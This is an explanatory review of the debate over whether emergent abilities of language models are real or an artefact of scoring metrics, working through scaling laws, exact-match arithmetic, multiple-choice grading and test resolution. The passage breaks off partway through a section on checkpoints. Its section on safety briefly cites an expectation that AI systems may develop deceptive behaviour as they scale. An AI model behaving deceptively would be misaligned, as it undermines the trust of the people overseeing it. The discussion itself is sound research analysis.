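# The dispute over whether emergent abilities of language models are a mirage, and what outside researchers could test

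## The claim that abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Emergent abilities are abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. Researchers at Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina brought the term into wide use in 2022, when they collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored about as well as guessing and large models scored far better. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers, and they called the effect a mirage. They had no access to most of the models, so the dispute also tests how much outsiders can settle by reanalysing other people's results. The dispute is still open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all of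 them.

### Loss, scale and benchmarks

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. Researchers state a model's scale either as its number of parameters (13B means 13 billion) or as its training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train it. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual approximation for training compute, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A 13B model trained on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10²² FLOPs.

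Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the loss on it is 0.69; at nine tenths, the loss is 0.11. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a fitted formula is a scaling law. In the version that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, it has a floor:

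L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is compute (or model size, or data), L∞ is the loss that remains however large C becomes, A is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. For language models, α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes only about 11 percent of the loss above L∞.

A scaling law lets a developer forecast a model's loss before training it, but not whether the model will be able to add. Researchers test abilities like addition with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The two that matter most in this dispute are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which random guessing scores 25 percent, and BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, from arithmetic to proverbs.

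### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The standard example comes from OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested them largely by few-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before a new question, and the model continues the text with no change to its parameters.

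Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random instances of each of ten kinds of arithmetic problem and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. The 13B model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and every other kind less than 10 percent of the time. The 175B model scored 80.2 percent on three-digit addition, 94.2 percent on three-digit subtraction and about 25 percent on four-digit problems. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since they found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. On most other tasks, performance improved fairly smoothly with model size.

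Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared results like these with the smooth loss curves. GPT-3 models under 6B parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit addition problems right, while the 13B model got 8 percent and the 175B model got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, where its small versions scored under 30 percent and the 280B version scored 60 percent. The researchers saw no contradiction between the two kinds of curve. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text moves slowly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages do.

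### The 2022 collection

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) generalized these scattered observations in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They count an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They infer from this that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a graph of score against scale, they look for a line that stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above chance.

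The table lists their main few-shot examples. The last column gives the next smaller model in the same family, taken from their inventory of models.

| Task | Model at which scores left chance level | Training compute (FLOPs) | Next smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7B |
| The same, with two-digit multiplication | LaMDA 68B (Google) | about 10²³ | 29B |
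| MMLU, 57-subject average | GPT-3 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla 70B (DeepMind) | 5 × 10²³ | 7.1B |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher 280B | 5 × 10²³ | 7.1B |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher 280B | 5 × 10²³ | 7.1B |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same sense in two sentences?) | PaLM 540B (Google) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62B |

The tested models are far apart in size. Gopher goes from 7.1B to 280B parameters, a factor of about forty, with nothing in between, so the two scores cannot show whether performance jumped at one size or climbed steadily across the interval. The arithmetic threshold also depends on the criterion used. Wei and colleagues place it at 13B, where three-digit addition reached 8 percent, because guessing would earn almost nothing under exact scoring. Brown and colleagues place the jump between 13B and 175B, where most answers became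 correct.

Word in Context is the best evidence that researchers found abilities hard to predict in practice. GPT-3 stayed near chance on this task at 175B parameters when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model of comparable size with a different design. PaLM later scored above chance at 540B with the same broad design as GPT-3, so more scale was enough.

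Wei and colleagues also count techniques as emergent if they help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs or more. The threshold was much lower for training a model to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", which helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters. Wei and colleagues don't treat a threshold as a fixed property of the ability. PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the larger GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, possibly because its training data was better.

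More examples soon followed. *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list on Wei's website, includes 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from other papers and twelve techniques. The MMLU subjects all belong to one exam with one scoring rule, and 44 of them appear at the same step, from Chinchilla 7B to Chinchilla 70B, so the list does not represent 137 independent findings.

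The 67 BIG-Bench tasks are about a third of the 210 that Wei and colleagues sorted by hand. Two co-authors made the judgments, and the group acknowledges that "near-random" is partly subjective. In their lists, scores on five versions of "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly with scale, while scores on "modified arithmetic" jumped. Scores on a test of common misconceptions jumped at GPT-3 175B, but scores on its Russian counterpart stayed flat in every model. Because so much depends on the details of a task, the lists are hard to read as a record of general skills, such as arithmetic, appearing at particular model sizes.

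### What was already known about metrics

Researchers already suspected before the 2023 critique that scoring rules produce some of the jumps. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount that the BIG-Bench researchers devised one indicator for steady improvement ("linearity") and another for sudden improvement ("breakthroughness"). Figure-of-speech detection, modified arithmetic and naming chemical elements scored high on breakthroughness. The BIG-Bench researchers also noticed that the leaps disappeared under smoother metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues, who sorted tasks by eye, put the chemical elements task among the smoothly improving ones, so the two groups that first charted these jumps disagreed about which tasks had them.

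Wei and colleagues acknowledged in section 5.1 of their paper that a long answer scored by exact string match gets no credit unless every part is right, so steady gains on the parts may look like a sudden gain on the whole. They accepted this as part of the explanation but gave two reasons why it could not be all of it. Jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and partial credit is impossible. Strict scoring of final answers also does not explain why the intermediate steps rise above chance at the point they do. The classification argument is weaker than it looks, because choosing one option is also scored as all or nothing, a point critics later built on.

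Their appendix reports a test of whether small LaMDA models were improving on six BIG-Bench tasks even where the task score was flat. The loss on the correct answers fell there on all six tasks, so the models were improving in a way that the score missed.

That result supports the later critics, but some details do not. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss curve bent visibly at the scale where the task score began to rise sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss at first fell for both correct and incorrect options, and the two diverged only around the scale where accuracy rose. Part of the smooth early improvement therefore had little to do with telling right answers from wrong ones. Wei and colleagues attributed this early fall to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. They also rescored three tasks with written answers under every metric that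 BIG-Bench supplied, including several that give credit for partial overlap with the target, and the jump appeared under all of them.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that the loss reveals progress in small models that task scores miss, but doesn't explain why the scores jump or predict the scale at which they will. The 2023 critique made a stronger version of this point, supported it with a mathematical model, and drew a much larger conclusion.

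### Two definitions of emergence

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) disputes the claim that models show "sharp and unpredictable changes in model outputs" on specific tasks as scale grows. The paper takes the idea of unpredictability from Wei and colleagues' statement that emergent abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolation, and the idea of sharpness from a sentence by Ganguli and colleagues. Wei and colleagues' own definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so an ability that appears gradually can also count as emergent.

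The stronger reading appears in Wei's own writing, not only in the critics'. Wei and colleagues likened the pattern to a phase transition. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a post on Google's research blog, Wei and Tay (2022) called a task emergent when performance on it "unpredictably surges" at a threshold. Wei and a co-author used nearly the same words in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022). Later writers merged the two ideas. Quanta Magazine explained "emergent" in 2024 as a sudden, unpredictable jump, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with a definition in which abilities "appear suddenly". In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) object to this usage, which they find in most of the roughly 100 papers in one survey, and ask what "cannot be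 predicted" means.

The evidence that would refute the claim depends on how emergence is defined. Suppose that successively larger models get one digit of a four-digit sum right, then two, then three, then all four. By the critics' definition this is not emergence, because the number of correct digits rises steadily and anyone could have predicted the rise by extending the trend. By the definition of Wei and colleagues, the ability to add four-digit numbers is still emergent, because the first three models cannot do it and the last one can. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the critique works if unpredictability was the reason for calling the behaviour emergent. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) treats emergence as the arrival of a new capability. On that view, no change of metric can confirm or refute emergence, and researchers can establish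 it only by examining the network's internal representations.

Refuting the claim under the weaker definition instead requires evidence that the small models already had the ability to some degree. This can be true of an ability reported as absent, because "absent" in practice means a score close to chance on a test of limited size. A model that answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts will most likely score zero on 2,000 questions. A larger test could show that the model had the ability but rarely succeeded. But someone who cares about usable skill can fairly reply that one success in 10,000 is not yet an ability, and more testing would not settle that disagreement.

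The inference that Wei and colleagues introduce with "thus" also has a gap. If a score is flat across the small models, nobody can extrapolate that score, but researchers might still predict the jump from another quantity measured on the same models. An ability can therefore be predictable even if it is absent in small models and appears abruptly in larger ones.

### Why safety researchers cared

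The claim was alarming because abilities that appear suddenly are hard to predict. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, had argued a year earlier that some new abilities would appear quite suddenly, and that a skill such as hacking could enable misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also expected deceptive behaviour to emerge as systems became better at planning and more aware of their surroundings. He estimated that a new capability took between six months and five years to become ubiquitous after its first signs, while institutions often need years or decades to react.

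Ganguli and colleagues added that smooth scaling laws make large models a safer investment and so speed up their development, while abrupt changes on specific tasks leave developers unsure what they are about to release. Harmful abilities could follow the same abrupt curve as three-digit addition. A company that tested its small models for such an ability and found nothing would have learned little about the next model, just as GPT-3's failure at Word in Context was a poor guide to PaLM's performance.

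Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this worry in their introduction. If the jumps are products of scoring, as they argue, a better-chosen metric should show early signs of a dangerous ability. But a smooth curve helps a safety team only if someone can use it to forecast the ability itself, and Wei and colleagues had already reported that they could not do this with the loss on their six tasks.

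## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 argument rests on a short calculation. They imagine a family of models whose loss falls smoothly with size and work out how those models would score under different metrics. Under two very common metrics, the smooth improvement looks like the curves that Wei and colleagues had collected.

### From loss to exact match

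Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this form for illustration, and the argument needs only a smooth fall. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of the correct token:

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, p climbs towards 1 without a break anywhere.

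Now take a question whose answer is L tokens long. Exact string match gives 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of scoring 1 is

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is the smallest number of tokens that one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. Zero is a perfect answer. Counting replacements only, its expected value is

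token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table works this through for an answer of five tokens.

| Chance that a token is correct (p) | Loss per token | Exact match | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Between the first row and the fourth, p rises by 0.2 at each step and the edit distance drops by one token. Exact match rises by 0.03, then 0.14, then 0.42. A small improvement in p adds 81 times as much to exact match at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.3. On a graph, exact match stays near zero and then rises sharply, although nothing special happens to the model when the sharp rise begins.

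A longer answer delays the rise in exact match but doesn't make it steeper on the usual graph, where model size is on a logarithmic axis. Exact match for an answer of L tokens is exp(−L(N/c)^α), so going from one token to L tokens has the same effect as shrinking the model by a factor of L^(1/|α|). The curve for a five-token answer therefore has the same shape as the single-token curve but sits further to the right. The single-token curve looks smooth by comparison because the plotted models are already on its upper part. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same delay factor for any test that requires several fields to be right at once. The steepness depends only on α, which is a problem for the argument.

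In the edit-distance formula, L counts tokens, which are not always digits. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that Llama 3 packs up to three digits into one token, while Qwen models use one token per digit, so the same sum can have a different L in different model families. Schaeffer and colleagues treat L(1 − p) as a lower bound on the distance, reasoning that surplus and missing tokens add to it. But the distance can be smaller than L(1 − p) when the answer is shifted. With one token per digit, 23451 differs from 12345 in all five positions, yet it takes only two edits to turn it into 12345, deleting the last 1 and inserting a 1 at the front.

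### Multiple choice

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the jumps on classification tasks to a step in the usual metric, multiple choice grade. This metric is 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

Take a question with two options, and let the probability on the correct one rise from 0.45 to 0.55 as models grow. The grade is 0 at 0.45 and still 0 at 0.49. At 0.51 it is 1, and it stays there. The Brier score measures the same improvement without a step. For two options, Schaeffer and colleagues define it as the squared difference between 1 and the probability on the correct option, so lower is better. It goes from 0.3025 at 0.45 to 0.2601 at 0.49, 0.2401 at 0.51 and 0.2025 at 0.55. (Some researchers add up the squared errors on all the options, which doubles these figures.)

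That example covers one question, but a benchmark score is an average over many. If every question behaved like this one, the score would go from 0 to 100 percent, whereas the published curves start near chance, at about 50 percent for two options. The step in the metric can make the average jump from chance only if many questions reach the 0.5 threshold together, so the small models must be nearly undecided on most questions. Suppose their probabilities on the correct options range evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. Half of them exceed 0.5, so the score is 50 percent, and adding 0.1 to every probability lifts it to 100 percent. If the probabilities range evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 instead, the same gain lifts the score only to 62.5 percent.

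When a question has more than two options, the grade also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, gives the example of a four-option question with probability 0.4 on the correct option. If the model divides the remaining 0.6 evenly, the correct option has the highest probability and the grade is 1. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, the grade is 0. The Brier score summed over options also changes, from 0.48 to 0.72, so switching to a continuous metric doesn't remove the dependence on wrong answers.

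On multiple-choice tasks, the loss depends on the probability of the correct option among all possible tokens, but the grade depends on its share of the probability given to the listed options. The simple derivation treats these two quantities as one. With two options, a small model might give 0.02 to the correct option and 0.03 to the wrong one, with the rest on irrelevant text. A larger model might give them 0.2 and 0.3. The loss on the correct option falls from 3.9 to 1.6, but that option's share stays at 0.4, so the model still picks the wrong answer. This fits what Wei and colleagues saw on their three multiple-choice tasks, where the loss at first fell for both correct and incorrect options.

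### Small tests and missing model sizes

A curved metric alone would give small models low scores, but they appear wholly unable to do the task only if the test is also too short to register their rare successes. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution, and they define a score's resolution as 1 divided by the number of test items. They compare it to flipping a coin twice, where the observed share of heads can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, whatever the coin's true bias.

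At p = 0.3, a model gets a five-token answer right about once in 411 attempts. On a 100-item test, it gets every answer wrong about 78 percent of the time, and the plotted score is then exactly zero. Those 100 answers still contain about 150 correct tokens out of 500. Exact match ignores them, but edit distance counts them, giving an average of about 3.5 with an uncertainty of about 0.1.

More test items also reveal the steady improvement. With 2,000 items, the same model would get about five right. But the number of items needed grows quickly with answer length. At p = 0.3, a ten-token answer is right about six times in a million. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) define resolution as the smallest difference in probability that an evaluation can detect. They improve it by sampling answers to the same question until one passes,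 up to 100,000 times. Their method does not suit multiple choice, where lucky guesses hide small gains. On 100 four-option questions, the random error is about four percentage points, so a model with a true score of 28 percent is indistinguishable from one that guesses.

The remaining factor on Schaeffer and colleagues' list is a shortage of large models on the graph. If a developer has trained only the models in the first, second and last rows of the table, the exact-match scores are 0.002, 0.03 and 0.86, which looks like a sudden jump. Models at p = 0.7 and 0.9 would have filled the gap between the last two scores. Gopher's missing middle sizes leave the same kind of gap. A better metric helps less here than with a short test, because the edit distance in those three rows also changes unevenly, from 3.5 to 2.5 to 0.15. Only someone who can train or obtain the missing models can fill the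 gap.

### Are token errors independent?

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true", but defend it because the results look like the published curves. How much the false assumption weakens their argument depends on how one measures p.

The loss on a target answer gives the probability of each token when all the tokens before it are correct. Multiplying those probabilities gives the exact chance that the model will produce the whole sequence, without assuming that the tokens are independent. The formula for edit distance can be wrong, because edit distance also counts the tokens a model writes after a mistake. Suppose p is 0.7 while all earlier tokens are correct, but 0.2 after any mistake. Exact match on five tokens is still 0.17, but the expected number of wrong tokens is 2.6, compared with 1.5 if p stayed at 0.7.

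Models behave somewhat like this. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied dictionary, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Accuracy on later turns fell as they planted more mistakes. Larger models were no less affected, but models trained to reason before answering mostly avoided the problem.

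If p is instead the measured share of correct tokens, the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p) however the errors cluster, but the exact-match formula can be wrong because exact match does depend on clustering. With 90 percent of tokens correct, five-token exact match could be as low as 0.5, if every mistake falls in a different answer, or as high as 0.9, if every wrong answer has all five tokens wrong. If the errors are independent, it is 0.59.

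Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the geometric formula on tasks of varying length. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, including addition, multiplication and list reversal. A constant, independent error rate per token fitted the results poorly. They got much better fits by assuming that small errors build up across the text until they cross a threshold, though this failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition. The experiment used reasoning models and varied task length, not model size. The results count against p^L as a description of real errors, but a different smooth formula could still turn steady progress into a late, steep rise.

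### Are all tokens equally hard?

Schaeffer and colleagues also call the assumption of a constant error rate "empirically false", and in arithmetic the error rate does vary with the digit's position. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that when Llama 2 multiplies 592 by 392 to get 232,064, it predicts the first digit confidently and correctly but fails on the last, which requires only 2 × 2. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B did well on the first and last digits of products and badly on the middle ones. Errors can also be far from uniformly random. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even 92.7 percent of the time, against about 44 percent by chance.

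When tokens differ in difficulty, exact match depends mostly on the hardest one. If four tokens of a five-token answer are each correct with probability 0.99 and the fifth with probability 0.1, exact match is about 0.10 and the expected edit distance is about 0.94 tokens. If a larger model suddenly learns the fifth token as well as the others, exact match jumps to 0.95. The edit distance falls by less than one token out of five, which could look like continued gradual progress on a graph, so the smooth metric would make a real change in the model hard to see. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) bases its model of long outputs on this idea, with a few key tokens carrying most of the risk of error.

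Variation between questions makes predictions from averages even less accurate. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.99 on half the questions and 0.09 on the other half. Its average loss is almost the same as that of a model with p = 0.3 on every question. The formula predicts an exact match of 0.002, but the true figure is 0.48. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they replace the average of a product with the product of averages, and call this "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry".

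Hu and colleagues redo the derivation with a separate loss for every token. They recover the simple formula only by assuming that every token's loss falls toward zero with the same exponent. If each token's loss could not fall below 0.05, five-token exact match would stay below 78 percent at any model size. They also prove that if several steps improve at different rates, the combined success rate grows more slowly than the simple formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits the overall rate. On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks they saw growth speed up instead, so the need to get many steps right can't explain the growth on those tasks.

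The formula also assumes that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, but testers often have it output the most probable token every time. If the correct token has probability 0.6 at every position, the model always answers correctly when it outputs the most probable token, but with random draws its chance of a correct answer is p^5, or about 0.08.

### Is the loss smooth on the task itself?

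Schaeffer and colleagues justify their most important assumption by pointing to scaling laws. Those laws describe the average loss on general text, but the derivation depends on the loss on the answers to a particular task.

The two must be very different. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured an exponent of 0.083 for the open Pythia models on general text, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. With an exponent of 0.083, the formula no longer produces a jump. A 1,400-fold increase in parameters, the full range of the GPT-3 family, would raise p from 0.3 to only 0.52 and five-token exact match from 0.002 to 0.04. Reaching p = 0.97 would take about 10¹⁹ times as many parameters. A tenfold increase in size could never raise exact match by more than about 7 percentage points, however long the answer.

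GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 percent at 13B parameters to 80 percent at 175B. For the formula to reproduce that rise, the loss on the answers must fall with an exponent of about 0.93, eleven times the exponent for general text. The loss may well have fallen smoothly at that rate, but the scaling laws for general text are not evidence that it did.

Michaud and colleagues show how a smooth average can arise from sudden changes. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The average loss also fell as a power law as the networks grew, although they learned each subtask abruptly, at a size specific to that subtask. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens of ordinary text dropped at one particular model size, but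 the loss on most tokens fell at several. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token itself, which the choice between exact match and edit distance could not have caused.

Researchers can also check whether one smooth p determines both metrics, because each could then be calculated from the other. On BIG-Bench's word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that edit distance improved at first, then plateaued, and correlated poorly with exact match.

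### What the derivation proves

The calculation shows that a score can jump while everything underlying it improves gradually. This holds even though some of the assumptions fail, because a single family of models that behaved as described would be enough to show that it can happen. A jump in exact match or multiple choice grade is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a jump in the model.

Whether the jump is then a mirage depends partly on what one wants to know. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares the model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The blog post accepts the derivation but denies that all emergent abilities are mirages, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step to be right, just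 as a sum requires every digit to be right. Sinha and colleagues show the practical effect by rearranging the formula to calculate how long a task a model can finish half the time. At 90 percent accuracy per step, it can finish a task of between six and seven steps, and at 99 percent, one of about 69.

The derivation can't show that any particular published jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but changed this to "possibly responsible for some" in the final version. A good fit between the formula and a published curve isn't enough evidence either, because anyone can take the fifth root of a five-token exact-match score, call it p, and get a value for every model, whether the models improved gradually or all at once. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to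 measure separately how often the models got individual tokens right, which requires the models' outputs or the models themselves.

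## What the outside researchers could examine

The Stanford team could not see the answers of most models in the 2022 collection, or the probabilities the models assigned to those answers. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were private. OpenAI let paying customers query four GPT-3 models, according to a footnote by Schaeffer and colleagues dated 15 March 2023. The team could also use BIG-Bench's public files of scores and some outputs, consult Wei's published list of reported abilities, and train its own small networks.

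| Evidence | What it covered | What the team could do with it | What that can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT, through OpenAI's paid interface | Four models: 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B | Ask new questions and score the answers in any way | Whether small models sometimes succeed, and whether a jump disappears under another metric |
| LaMDA outputs in BIG-Bench | Existing answers to fixed questions | Rescore the same answers | Whether the metric produces the jump in this family |
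| Published BIG-Bench scores | Several families, including private ones | Count apparent jumps under each metric | Whether jumps cluster under certain metrics |
| Wei's hand-made list | Abilities that Wei judged emergent | Count them by metric | The same, with cases that the other side chose |
| The team's own vision networks | Small image models | Train new models and choose the metric | Whether a metric can create a jump where improvement is steady |
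| PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla | Published scores only | Neither query nor rescore | How the reported scores vary with size, under the reported metric |

### New questions for GPT-3

A researcher who can query a model can choose which questions to ask, how many to ask, and how the model picks its tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They used temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most probable token, and temperature 1, where it draws tokens randomly according to their probabilities. Because they could generate more questions, they could check whether a model that scored zero was unable to do the task or only rarely right.

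Money was a minor obstacle. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of withdrawn models, gives prices from $0.40 per million tokens for the smallest model to $20 for the largest. If a question with its examples and answer takes 50 tokens, 10,000 questions would have cost 20 cents on the smallest model and $10 on the largest. A million questions on the smallest would have cost $20.

The sizes of these models are less certain than they look on a graph. OpenAI sold them under the names Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and Schaeffer and colleagues give the parameter counts without a source. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, inferred the sizes by comparing the four models' benchmark scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. On one benchmark, Curie scored 68.5 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for the 6.7B model and 70.9 percent for the 13B model in the paper. EleutherAI considered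 the overall match suggestive but not "ironclad".

OpenAI also sold each size in two versions, the original GPT-3 model and an InstructGPT model that it had trained further to follow instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues refer to "the InstructGPT/GPT-3 family" and don't specify which versions they queried. The choice of version could matter, because further training changes performance without changing size. Wei and colleagues cite a 1.3B InstructGPT model that human raters preferred to much larger models.

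### Old answers, published scores and new networks

The LaMDA files allowed a more controlled comparison because the models and their answers stayed the same and only the metric changed. Any change in the shape of the curve must therefore come from the metric. The model sizes are also closer together. Wei and colleagues list 13 LaMDA models, from 2.1M to 137B parameters, and each one above 8.6B is 2 to 3.5 times as large as the one before.

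Outside researchers can rescore a model with a new metric only if more than its original score was recorded. Schaeffer and colleagues could calculate a Brier score for LaMDA, for example, because BIG-Bench had recorded enough data to determine the probability the model gave to the correct option. But they could not add questions, and changing the metric cannot show how LaMDA would have done on a larger set. Logical arguments, one of the tasks on which Wei and colleagues report a jump for LaMDA, has only 32 questions, so the model's score can move only in steps of about three percentage points.

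For the private model families, outsiders had only the scores to work from, but there were many of them. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) at the University of Southern California extracted 56,143 records from BIG-Bench, covering 51 models in six families and 313 subtasks. The families include PaLM, Gopher, and GPT-3 from 125M to 175B parameters. They do not include LaMDA by name, but a Google family called BIG-G covers the same range of sizes and is probably the same set of models.

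Ye and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model family, the model's size, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. It explained more than 95 percent of the variation in scores in randomly held-out records. It did almost as well on the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and modified arithmetic was among the five most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues suspect that the training records already included the same jump in other models, or in the same model with a different number of examples. Prediction remained difficult when they withheld every score of the largest GPT-3 or PaLM model, so public scores were a poor guide to a model larger than any in the training records.

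Counting published jumps by metric can show that they cluster on a few metrics, but they may cluster there only because most scores use those metrics, not because the metrics produce the jumps. After applying earlier filters, Ye and colleagues found that 93 percent of the remaining records used one of three metrics: exact string match, multiple choice grade or ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference text. This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that two metrics account for over 92 percent of the BIG-Bench abilities on Wei's list. Because Schaeffer and colleagues used that list, they could not have picked the cases to suit their argument, but they also inherited Wei's judgments about which curves counted as emergent.

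The team could control both the size of their own vision networks and the scoring rule. They could first confirm that a family of networks improved steadily, then look for a metric that made the improvement appear sudden. Like the derivation, such an experiment can prove that a metric is enough to create a jump, but not that it caused the jumps in GPT-3.

### The missing 13B model

OpenAI had trained eight sizes of GPT-3 but sold access to only four, leaving out 125M, 760M, 2.7B and 13B. The 13B model mattered most. Wei and colleagues place the jump in three-digit addition at that size. They give the same threshold for a BIG-Bench arithmetic test that includes two-digit multiplication, one of the two tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues chose. The other task was four-digit addition, where Wei and colleagues place the jump at 175B, so the 13B model would have been the largest one below the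 jump.

Without the 13B model, the family that researchers can query jumps from 6.7B parameters to 175B, a factor of 26. Suppose the average edit distance on a task is 3 tokens at 6.7B and 1 token at 175B. If it fell steadily with the logarithm of model size, it would be about 2.6 at 13B. If it were 3 at 13B, all the improvement would have come after that size, and if it were 1.2, nearly all of it would have come from the doubling between 6.7B and 13B. The graph of the four available models would look the same in all three cases.

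Published scores could not fill this gap, because Brown and colleagues had reported only how often the 13B model got whole answers right, and calculating edit distance requires the answers themselves.

The gap in model sizes is also a problem for the original claim. Even the full set of eight GPT-3 models has nothing between 13B and 175B parameters, a factor of more than 13, so GPT-3 has the same weakness as Gopher, which also lacks middle sizes. Results from four GPT-3 models could show that edit distance improves at sizes where exact match is near zero, which is important evidence against a complete absence of the ability, but not that the improvement is smooth in the region where the two sides disagreed.

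### Checkpoints, repeated runs and token probabilities

Testing more model sizes would not have settled every question. A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developer saves partway through training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can see whether a model acquires a skill gradually or within a short stretch of training, and they can add many points to a graph without training more models. The Stanford team had no such checkpoints for GPT-3 or the private model families.

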